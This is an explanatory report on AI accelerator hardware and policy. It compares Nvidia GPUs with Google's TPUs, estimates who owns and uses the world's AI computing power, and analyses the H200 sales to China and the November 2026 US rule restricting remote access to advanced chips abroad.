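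These racks are harder to install. According to Epoch AI, a GB200 system draws about 1,833 watts per GPU, so a rack needs roughly 130 kilowatts, as much as 13 H100 servers. Overheating reportedly delayed many installations for months in early 2025. But the GB200's peak 8-bit throughput per watt of server power is about 1.8 times the H100's.

Google already had large linked groups, and Ironwood keeps the design of the TPU v4 pod, in which optical switches join cubes of 64 chips. An Ironwood pod has 144 cubes, up from 64 in a TPU v4 pod. In Nvidia's rack, switches connect every GPU to every other, but a TPU has direct links to only six neighbours, so data for a distant chip must pass through others. The longest route in a block of 16 by 24 by 24 chips takes 32 hops. Long routes matter little when chips add up gradients, because each chip mostly passes partial sums to its neighbours.

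### Why Google split training from inference

Long routes slow a model down more when it is answering a user. It writes one token at a time, and at each layer the chips exchange small amounts of data and wait for the results. If a model has 100 layers with two exchanges each, saving a microsecond per exchange saves 0.2 milliseconds per token. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens would finish 20 seconds sooner.

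In April 2026 Google announced separate chips for training and inference, the TPU 8t and TPU 8i. Vahdat wrote in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that the company had foreseen rising demand for inference several years earlier, and that the growth of AI agents had led it to specialise. The 8t can do more arithmetic per second and connects into larger pods, while the 8i has faster memory. The 8i also has 384 megabytes of on-chip memory, three times as much as Ironwood, to keep the data a model needs for each new token close to the arithmetic units.

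The 8i also has a different network. Four chips on a board all connect to one another, eight boards form a fully connected group, and 36 groups form a fully connected pod. Data needs at most seven hops to travel between any two chips, compared with 16 in a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips. It takes up to three hops to reach the chip with a link to the right group, one to cross to that group, and up to three more to reach its destination.

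The split is a smaller change than the announcement suggests. Google had sold economical chips beside more powerful ones since the v5e and v5p of 2023. Vahdat also notes that both new chips can run training and inference, so a regulator could not assume that a data centre full of 8i chips never trains a model.

### Release dates and design partners

Sources disagree about when these chips became available, mostly because they give dates for different events. Nvidia said in January 2026 that Rubin was in full production and promised products for the second half of the year. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales by the end of its quarter in July, though it started shipping the chips soon afterwards. Google announced Ironwood in April 2025, seven months before it became generally available to rent. In April 2026, Google promised general availability of the 8t and 8i later that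 year.

Chips that have been delivered may not be running yet. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) listed about 110,000 Blackwell GPUs at xAI's Colossus 2 data centre as still being installed in July 2026. But Epoch AI, which checks sites against satellite images and company filings, thinks the first 110,000 were running by October 2025.

Broadcom, Google's main partner in designing TPUs, has a long-term agreement covering future generations, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. Google's newer partner is the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek. In *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026), Counterpoint Research expects that in 2027 Broadcom will still have 60% of the market for helping companies design such chips, despite competition from Google's alliance with MediaTek.

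It is unclear how Broadcom and MediaTek divided the latest TPUs. Earlier press reports linked MediaTek with a cheaper TPU for inference, but Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in September 2026 that his company had begun production shipments of the 8i, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

### Measured speed and cost

Tan also said that the 8i's performance was comparable to that of Nvidia's Rubin, if not better. Chip for chip, the specifications don't support this, since Rubin has more than twice the 8i's memory bandwidth and at least three times its 4-bit speed. The claim could still be true of a large system or of performance per dollar, but Broadcom has a strong incentive to make it.

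The best check on such claims is MLPerf, a set of timed tests from the industry group MLCommons. Companies run the tests on their own machines, but they follow common rules, and rivals can examine the entries. The training tests measure how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed quality.

In the June 2025 round of the MLPerf training benchmark, Blackwell GPUs trained on a task based on Llama 3.1 405B about 2.2 times as fast as the same number of Hopper GPUs, the H100's generation. That was slightly below the 2.5 times expected from their 8-bit specifications. A system of 2,496 Blackwells finished in 27.3 minutes. In November 2025, a system of 2,560 took 18.8 minutes, making it about 40% faster per GPU with the same generation of chip. Much of the gain came from better software and a switch to 4-bit arithmetic. With 5,120 GPUs, the test took 10 minutes.

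The results for TPUs are older. In November 2024, 2,048 v5p chips completed a GPT-3 test in 29.6 minutes. The same number of Trillium chips were only about 8% faster, despite having twice the peak speed. Trillium has less memory and slower links than the v5p. In the same round, 11,616 H100s took 3.44 minutes and 6,144 v5ps took 11.77 minutes, so the H100 did about 1.8 times as much work per chip. The H100's peak speed is 2.2 times the v5p's, which suggests that the v5ps ran closer to their peak. Google did not enter the November 2025 round, so its results can't be used to compare Ironwood with Blackwell.

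Google has a clearer advantage on cost. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays Broadcom about $12,000 for an Ironwood chip, or $5,100 per H100 equivalent (H100e). Nvidia's customers pay perhaps $33,000 to $42,000 for a GB200, or $13,000 to $17,000 per H100e. The gap in total cost is smaller, because TPUs also need buildings, power and networks. SemiAnalysis estimates that an Ironwood costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200. All these figures are analysts' estimates, and those for TPUs are Google's own costs, not what an outside customer would pay.

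Customers who rented Blackwells in 2025 paid about as much for each unit of 8-bit speed as those who rented H100s. SemiAnalysis's survey from August of that year put three-year rentals at $1.30 an hour for an H100 and $3.30 for a GB200, which is 2.53 times as fast at 8-bit precision. Blackwell customers also got larger memory, faster links and a 4-bit mode.

### What each developer trains on

Developers say less about their hardware than they did in 2022, and the missing details often come from press reports. The table separates the companies' own statements from outside estimates.

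| Developer | Its own statements | Outside estimates |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | trained GPT-5.3-Codex on Nvidia GB200 racks | Epoch AI: almost entirely Nvidia in 2025 |
| Anthropic | uses Google TPUs, Amazon Trainium and Nvidia GPUs | Epoch AI: about half of its capacity was Trainium2 at the end of 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | trained Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on TPUs | none needed for the type of chip |
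| Meta | trained Llama 4 Behemoth, never released, on 32,000 GPUs | Epoch AI: Meta's stock is about 80% Nvidia and 20% AMD |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | trains on Nvidia GPUs at its Colossus sites | Epoch AI: about 340,000 GPUs there at the end of 2025 |

When Anthropic announced a large TPU agreement in October 2025, it said it used Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs, and called Amazon its primary training partner. This contradicts some press reports that Anthropic trains its Claude models on TPUs alone. Anthropic did not say in the announcement which chips trained which model.

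The physical evidence fits Anthropic's description. Epoch AI estimates that the campus Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Their computing power is equivalent to that of 470,000 H100s, about 40% of all the computing power Anthropic used.

Google has published the most about training methods. Its report on Gemini 2.5 describes a run on several 8,960-chip pods of TPU v5p in more than one data centre. When some chips failed, the rest could resume within tens of seconds, whereas earlier systems had waited ten minutes or more for replacements. The chips spent about 93% of the run computing.

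Meta reported that each GPU training Behemoth achieved 390 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. That is 20% of the H100's 8-bit peak, and slightly below the 400 trillion Meta achieved on the same chip in 16-bit arithmetic with Llama 3. Behemoth was a mixture of experts, which needs more communication between GPUs, so comparing the two runs doesn't isolate the effect of lower precision. But the result shows that a chip's peak 8-bit speed can be a poor measure of its training speed.

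OpenAI is adding chip suppliers. Air Street Press counts 26 gigawatts of announced contracts, of which 10 are for Nvidia systems, 6 for AMD chips and 10 for a custom chip that OpenAI is developing with Broadcom. OpenAI's data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so most of the contracted capacity is still only planned. Broadcom had begun shipping the custom chip by September 2026.

### From revenue to a number of chips

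Neither Nvidia nor Google regularly publishes how many accelerators it sells. The most widely used estimates come from Epoch AI, which calculates them from financial data.

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI divides this revenue among the types of chip on sale, based mainly on Nvidia's remarks to investors, then divides each type's share by an estimated average price. For example, it attributes about $126 billion to the H100 and H200, which would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000.

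Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's sales can be checked against a public statement by Nvidia's Jensen Huang. In late 2025 he said that the company had sold 4 million Hoppers and 6 million Blackwells outside China. For the Blackwells he was counting pieces of silicon, and each GPU has two, so the second figure means 3 million GPUs. The model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. These differences partly cancel, and the model's total in H100 equivalents is about 7% below Huang's.

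Google doesn't sell most of its TPUs, so there is no sales revenue to divide by a price, but it does pay Broadcom for them. Broadcom took in about $20 billion from AI chips in its 2025 financial year. About 65% of that, or $13 billion, came from custom accelerators, of which Google probably paid for around $12 billion. Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU by adding up the cost of the silicon, memory and packaging and assuming that Broadcom keeps about 60% of the price as gross profit. An Ironwood that costs around $5,000 to make would therefore sell for about $12,000.

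The estimated number of chips depends heavily on which TPUs Google bought. If it had spent the whole $12 billion on Trillium, at $4,100 each, it would have bought 2.9 million chips, but only 1 million if it had spent it all on Ironwood. Those purchases equal 2.7 million and 2.3 million H100 equivalents, so the estimate of computing power depends much less on the mix. An error in the assumed price would affect that estimate more. One research firm put Ironwood at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money.

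Estimates for Amazon are even less reliable. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had deployed about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but a month later Amazon disclosed a figure of 1.4 million.

### Who owns the world's accelerators

By the end of 2025 the world's chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Because installation takes time, fewer were in operation, about 16 million H100e if it takes three months and about 12 million if it takes six. For most individual chips, the top of Epoch AI's range is about twice the bottom.

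Nvidia had supplied more than 13 million H100 equivalents, or about two-thirds of the total. Its share of new sales was similar. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts its share at 65.5% of the computing power that the five largest sellers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Google's TPUs made up about 22%, and chips from AMD, Amazon and Huawei made up the rest.

Google owned the most AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that it had around 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. TPUs made up about three-quarters of that (estimated range 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e), and the rest was mostly Nvidia GPUs. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024.

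Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were 4.5 million H100 equivalents. If they kept growing at that pace, buyers added some 22 million in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all earlier years combined. Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, or more than half of Google's TPU stock nine months earlier.

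Air Street Press, which tracks named clusters through public announcements, had found only about 100,000 GB200s and GB300s in operation by July 2026, with another 309,000 being installed. Nvidia had sold around 3 million Blackwells by October 2025. Most of the chips are therefore at sites that no public list identifies, or in clusters whose owners have not disclosed which chips they contain.

### How much the frontier developers use

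The companies that train the best-known models use much less than half of the chips ever sold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025, covering research, training and inference:

| Developer | H100e (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
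| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100 equivalents. That is 38% of the computing power in operation if installation takes three months, and about half if it takes six. Much of the rest runs smaller companies' models and systems that choose advertisements and social media posts.

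OpenAI's figure is relatively reliable because the company disclosed that its data centres use 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power. Epoch AI split that power among generations of Nvidia chips, then divided each share by the power one chip of that generation needs. A separate calculation based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing gives 1.64 million H100e, very close to the first result.

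The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a motive to understate the figure, but Anthropic's reported spending of $6.8 billion would suggest an even smaller fleet. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the low spending. For DeepMind and Meta, the main uncertainty is how much of the parent company's fleet they get. Epoch AI assumes about half in both cases and describes part of this as guesswork.

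Anthropic and Google both agreed in 2026 to rent computing power from SpaceX, a competitor. In May Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and part of Colossus 2. Google, which owns more computing power than any other company, agreed to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October. That is about $11.50 per GPU-hour, more than three times the price of a long-term GB200 rental a year earlier. Google has its own chip programme, so it probably agreed to pay this much because it needed capacity faster than it could build it.

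### TPUs leave Google's data centres

Until 2025, outsiders could use TPUs only by renting them from Google. In October of that year, Google and Anthropic announced an agreement for up to a million TPUs, worth tens of billions of dollars. A million Ironwood TPUs would have as much computing power as 2.3 million H100s, about twice what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

Anthropic is buying some of these chips rather than renting them. According to SemiAnalysis, Broadcom sells a first batch of 400,000 Ironwoods directly to Anthropic, in finished racks worth about $10 billion, and Google rents out the other 600,000 through its cloud. The racks cost about $25,000 per chip, roughly double what Google pays for the bare chip, because the price also covers servers, cabling and Broadcom's profit. Broadcom confirmed in December 2025 that Anthropic was behind a $10 billion order and had placed another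 for $11 billion, according to *Anthropic's $21B Broadcom Order Signals TPU Momentum vs Nvidia* (2025).

In April 2026 Anthropic said it would get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, two and a half times its estimated total capacity at the end of 2025. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone are helping to pay for it. CRN reports that they and Broadcom completed a first financing of $35 billion in June 2026 for one gigawatt of Anthropic's equipment.

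Meta may be the next big TPU customer. The Information reported in November 2025 that Meta was discussing whether to install TPUs in its own data centres from 2027, and SemiAnalysis had already named it as a large buyer. The evidence is weaker than for Anthropic, whose agreement both companies confirmed. Meta is also developing its own accelerators with Broadcom, and Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* lists those separately from Broadcom's TPU business.

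### What a regulator now has to watch

When Google kept every TPU, its records covered all of them, so a regulator could ask Google who was using them, and Google could close a user's account. With the TPU racks that Broadcom sells, one company may supply the chips, another finance them, a third run the building and a fourth train models there. The company training the models may have no account with Google that Google could close.

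Public estimates will probably become less accurate for the same reason. Epoch AI (2026) attributed every TPU to Google in its ownership figures for 2025 and plans to revise that as outside sales grow. It will also become harder to estimate the number of chips from Broadcom's revenue, because part of that revenue now comes from complete racks and prices vary by customer.

Direct sales also make the export rules matter more for TPUs. Ironwood's total processing performance is 36,912 (4,614 × 8), nearly eight times the limit of 4,800, so the 2023 rule already required a licence to send one to China or to a Chinese company's data centre abroad. The rule had little practical effect on TPUs while Google shipped them only to itself. Other companies that own TPUs can resell them, so customs officers and resellers who have learned to recognise Nvidia servers will need to recognise TPU racks too.

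TPUs would be less attractive to smugglers than Nvidia GPUs. TPUs work best in groups of 64 or more with special cabling, few engineers outside Google and its customers know how to run them, and Google supplies the software that translates programs into TPU instructions. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks are also awkward to smuggle, because they weigh more than a tonne and need liquid cooling. But Nvidia's partners also sell Blackwells in ordinary eight-GPU servers, which are much easier to move and resell.

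## December 2025 to December 2026: H200 sales to China and the rule on renting chips abroad

In December 2025, after meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200's total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's computing power, is 6.7 times that of the H20, Nvidia's earlier chip for China.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had spent months lobbying for the change. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Opponents wanted to limit Chinese AI laboratories' computing power, which the H200 would increase.

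### The conditions for selling an H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The table compares the makers' published specifications with these limits.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Below both ceilings? |
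|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | yes |
| Trillium (TPU v6e) | 14,688 | 1,640 | yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | no |
| Ironwood (TPU v7) | 36,912 | 7,400 | no |

BIS seems to have set the ceilings just high enough for the MI325X, whose TPP is 0.4% below the limit. The bandwidth ceiling deals with the weakness the H20 exposed.

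The chip also had to be on sale in the United States already, and the exporter had to certify that sales to China would not delay any American order or use factory capacity needed for American customers. Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau.

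The cap would probably have kept Google from selling Trilliums to China, even though the chip is below both ceilings. Google kept nearly all of its TPUs in its own data centres, and half of the few it had shipped to customers would have been too small a number to make much of a business.

An independent laboratory had to test each shipment in the United States before export. The laboratory had to be headquartered there and have no financial interest in the sale. It could test a sample instead of every chip. The test confirmed that the chips matched the licence application, including their TPP, memory and link speed. It couldn't show what the customer would do with them, so BIS relied on the buyer to screen its users and keep out unauthorised ones. Applicants also had to list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

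The 25% tariff was a separate measure, but it depended on the rule allowing case-by-case review only for exports from the United States. Chips sent to China from anywhere else still faced a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so each chip had to go to the United States first, and the government charged the tariff when it arrived. One objection to the government's 15% share of H20 revenue was that the Constitution bans taxes on exports. The tariff avoided this objection because it was a tax on imports.

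### Where the H200s went

The US government approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Beijing then restricted imports of the chip because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a November 2026 Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter mainland China. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

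US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so chips stored there should already have had American licences. Under the 50% cap, exporting 600,000 of them would have required shipping at least 1.2 million H200s to American customers. Those 600,000 chips would have about half as much computing power as China had legally imported or produced by the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's figures.

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. That figure covers all licensed Hopper data-centre products, and the company did not say how much came from the H200. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, which roughly fits the report of 10,000 for each of several buyers. The chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $18 billion at the same price, so Nvidia cannot have recorded most of them as sales in that quarter. It may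 have sold them earlier or still owned them, or the reported number of chips in Hong Kong may be too high.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that "we are no longer shipping licensed Hopper data centre products to China". The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that she did not explain why. She also did not say whether the halt was permanent. China had already largely refused the H200, according to Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher whose view is reported in UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*, citing TechCrunch. For most of 2026, Beijing's policy seems to have limited the number of H200s in Chinese data centres more than American policy did.

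As with the H20, Beijing's restrictions weaken Huang's case for selling to China. Many Chinese companies wanted the chips, but their government was willing to leave them short of computing power, at least for a while, to help its own chip industry.

### The rule on remote access

Chinese developers could also use Nvidia's chips by renting them in other countries. According to the same TechCrunch report, leading Chinese laboratories had gained access to Blackwell chips outside China, although the United States did not allow exports of those chips to China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, far above their rank by size of economy. Some of those chips may have gone on to China illegally, but Chinese customers used many of them remotely.

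On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. It took effect on 19 November, before any public comment, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027. The BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies don't usually say this about their own rules, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes it as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue this one.

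The rule came out days after Huang left Nvidia following press reports about his private life. One described a relationship with a woman whom the US government was investigating for possibly aiding China's spy agency and helping to smuggle chips. These are allegations, and Beijing has denied trying to spy on him. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may have affected the timing, but it probably didn't produce the policy, because lawyers had been expecting some of these changes and BIS had asked for advice on chip rentals as early as 2023.

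### The trigger of 12,000,000 TPP

The main new control requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to certain data centres outside the United States. It applies if the sender knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent, are in China. BIS decides applications case by case.

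Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the chips involved. National Law Review divides the trigger by each chip's TPP and gets 758 H100s or 334 B200s. The other figures below come from the same calculation, using Nvidia's and Google's published speeds.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
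| Nvidia GB300 | 60,000 | 201 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 or 200,000 | 86 or 61 |
| Trillium (TPU v6e) | 14,688 | 817 |
| Ironwood (TPU v7) | 36,912 | 326 |
| TPU 8t | 50,400 | 239 |
| TPU 8i | 40,400 | 298 |

Rubin has two values because Nvidia advertises a higher 4-bit speed for inference than for training. If BIS counts the higher value, a single rack of 72 Rubins exceeds the trigger. An Ironwood pod contains 9,216 chips, and fewer than 4% of them are enough to reach the trigger.

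These are small numbers for a data centre. The 758 H100s would draw roughly a megawatt, while BIS had advised exporters in its May 2025 guidance to look closely at sites above 10 megawatts. The trigger is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP a year that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import outside the national caps.

For frontier training, 758 H100s are very few. At 40% utilisation, they would need almost 13 months for a run of 10^25 FLOP. But at the speed of DeepSeek's H800s, which have the same TPP, they could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about five months. So a Chinese developer can rent enough computing power abroad to do serious research and train a model of V3's size without anyone needing a licence under this control, but it can't rent a cluster like the ones that train the best American models.

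WilmerHale interprets the trigger as applying to the combined total a data centre provides to all covered companies. A Malaysian data centre that rented one eight-GPU H100 server to each of 100 Chinese customers would exceed it, though none of those customers could train a large model alone. The total also includes "linked data centres", which are separate sites that have a physical or digital connection, share resources and work as a unified whole. Without this provision, an operator could have stayed under the trigger by putting 700 H100s in each of ten buildings.

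The reverse case is harder for BIS. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated companies, and each company would be below the trigger. If the developer trained one model across all five, the sites might count as linked, but no supplier could easily find out. Training across distant sites has become more practical since 2023, so this is a gap, though training a large model this way is still slow and awkward.

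### Knowing the customer's customers

A chip seller must now obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers and be able to show them to BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone in China or another covered country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. BIS added this requirement so that companies could not escape the rule by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary.

In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. If a data-centre operator cannot or will not provide enough information, the seller is presumed to know of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. An operator that says nothing about its customers should therefore find it hard to buy chips.

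The rule also covers some customers that are not Chinese. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that access "for" a Chinese company includes access by another customer that trains models for that company or provides models to it. A Singaporean start-up that rented chips to build a model for a Chinese bank could count towards the trigger. Read literally, the same words could apply to a business that sells Chinese firms ordinary access to its model. BIS will probably have to clarify this, because data-centre operators seldom know who their customers sell to.

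The duties continue after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents them to Chinese companies above the trigger, it needs a licence for the change, even if it played no part in importing them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that sellers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement. A company also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign product, because the exemption that export law often gives to foreign goods with a small share of American content does not apply.

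Data centres already above the trigger have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect had 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

The main exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", which choose products, services or content for users. The system must be designed and used only for that purpose and cannot generate new content, and the exporter must file a report with BIS. ByteDance could rent any number of chips abroad to decide which video to show next, provided it never used them to run a chatbot. The exemption spares a large and fairly harmless business, but BIS will have trouble enforcing its limits because a tenant can switch the same GPUs from one use to the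 other without moving any hardware.

### Licences for five countries and tighter rules for factories

The trigger does little to stop smuggling, because someone smuggling chips to China will not say so on a customer form. To address this, BIS now requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever their use. It considers how well each country enforces its own export controls and how closely it works with BIS. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Holland & Knight also list a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, except for deals involving only organisations the US government has approved in advance.

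Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in the five countries without this licence. The supplier must send BIS a monthly report listing the parties and their owners, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, according to National Law Review (2026). If suppliers report honestly, BIS will know for the first time how many advanced chips American companies are sending to these countries. It will still need other ways to learn whether the chips stay there.

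BIS also changed the rules for factories, because a Chinese company can design its own accelerator and have a foreign factory make it, as Huawei did at TSMC through another company. Factories must presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. BIS has removed two ways of showing this when the designer or its parent company is in China, one of several dozen other listed countries or one of the five newly covered ones. The designer must now usually have BIS approval or count as authorised under its rules.

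Factories also need a licence, whatever the destination, to deliver controlled data-centre chips to a designer that is neither approved nor authorised. This affects designers in some friendly countries too. One headquartered in Israel, for example, cannot qualify as authorised, so its deliveries may stop at once unless BIS has already approved it. Morrison Foerster writes that some parts of the rule were unexpected.

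BIS formally repealed the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule. The repeal removed the ranking of countries, the exemptions that went with it and the control on exporting the parameters of the most powerful closed models. BIS kept the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and the servers that contain them. The new system has no national caps and is less restrictive for most countries than the Diffusion Rule would have been, though it is more restrictive for data centres that want Chinese customers.

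### What changes for Google and other cloud companies

The new control has no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad. If Chinese customers of a Google data centre in Singapore had access to more than 325 Ironwoods, Google would need a licence to send additional advanced chips to the site. Google could hardly claim not to know who was using the chips, because it would be exporting them, running the data centre and renting out access.

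Google could ship to Singapore without the separate country licence because its headquarters are in the United States, but it would have to report the shipments. The provision on linked sites may matter more, because cloud companies balance work among data centres. If BIS treated a company's whole foreign network as one linked group, a total of 326 Ironwoods across that network could trigger the licence requirement. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing power for Chinese customers from the rest.

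The control does not apply to data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company that loses access to TPUs in Singapore might rent the same TPUs in Iowa, unless some other restriction applies to it. The Iowa data centre is under direct US jurisdiction, and investigators can visit it with a warrant. The extra distance would hardly matter for training, though a chatbot's users in Asia might notice a short delay.

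Smaller cloud companies may have the hardest time. A neocloud (a company that mainly rents out accelerators) may have borrowed money to buy its GPUs, expecting Chinese tenants to pay for them. It now has to apply for a licence, find other customers or keep those tenants below the trigger. It also has to reveal part of its customer list to its suppliers, because Nvidia and the server makers must see its customer checks before they sell it more chips.

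### Whether BIS had the authority

Congress gave BIS the power to control exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. BIS had long advised that a company providing computing power was not shipping any of these to its customer. It had also supported a bill that would let it control remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to do so. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has the statutory authority to impose every part of the rule.

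BIS's legal case is probably stronger for some parts of the rule than for others. It is strongest for new shipments, because a GPU on its way to Malaysia is certainly an export, and BIS has often required licences because of what a buyer will do with a product. The case for regulating chips already installed abroad is weaker but has some support, because the export regulations define a transfer within a country to include a change in an item's end use. The case is weakest for a data centre that already had Chinese tenants, if no chip moves and no use changes. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licence would lift for the operator.

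BIS also says that some rentals have been illegal since 2023, though its own document from that year does little to support this. It interprets the rule to mean that chips were "for" a Chinese company if that company bought them, directly or indirectly, or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It wants companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves.

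On this view, if a Malaysian company bought 1,000 H100s in 2024 to rent 600 of them to a Chinese developer, both the company and any seller that knew of the plan broke the law. A court might accept the new reading for future conduct but be reluctant to punish a company that relied on BIS's earlier advice. Companies may still comply with the demand to report themselves, because few want to be the test case, particularly if they need BIS to approve their next shipment.

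On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) partly prepared for the rule on renting chips abroad by issuing its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. The guidance restates the 2023 licence requirement for exports to Chinese-owned companies outside China. That requirement is much less controversial than the rental rule because it concerns companies that receive the chips themselves.

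### Megaspeed and the problem of enforcement

The Singaporean company Megaspeed shows why BIS wants records from data centres. Megaspeed, which was part of a Chinese games company until 2023, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres in South-East Asia. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get around the export controls, and that police in Singapore were also looking into the company. Megaspeed said it had obeyed the law. Nvidia said it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted its chips.

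The allegations remain unproven, and the missing chips in Epoch AI's count could have been in storage or at another site. An investigator has to establish where the chips are, who owns the company and who uses the computing power. Until the new rule, the user's identity had no clear legal consequence, so a company that rented openly to Chinese customers could reasonably say it was doing nothing wrong.

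Huang testified before the Senate on 3 December 2026, and Nvidia had by then set up a board committee on national security and export controls. The new paperwork may matter more for enforcement, because prosecutors can ask for it if a seller ships to a data centre without checking its tenants. Customer checks can still be false, as shipping papers have been in several smuggling cases, and BIS has to find enough staff to read them.

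### Lost sales and China's response

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the following year by $44 billion to $62 billion. Licensed sales inside China, at $2.4 billion a quarter, would have come to less than $10 billion a year. If the forecast is even roughly right, chips for data centres outside China, many with Chinese tenants, had become a much bigger business for Nvidia than H200 sales to China.

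Kress said that the rule would not affect Nvidia's overall revenue, because customers were already waiting for more chips than it could supply. Nvidia may lose orders from South-East Asia but sell the same chips elsewhere, as long as demand exceeds production. If demand weakens, the lost orders will reduce its revenue.

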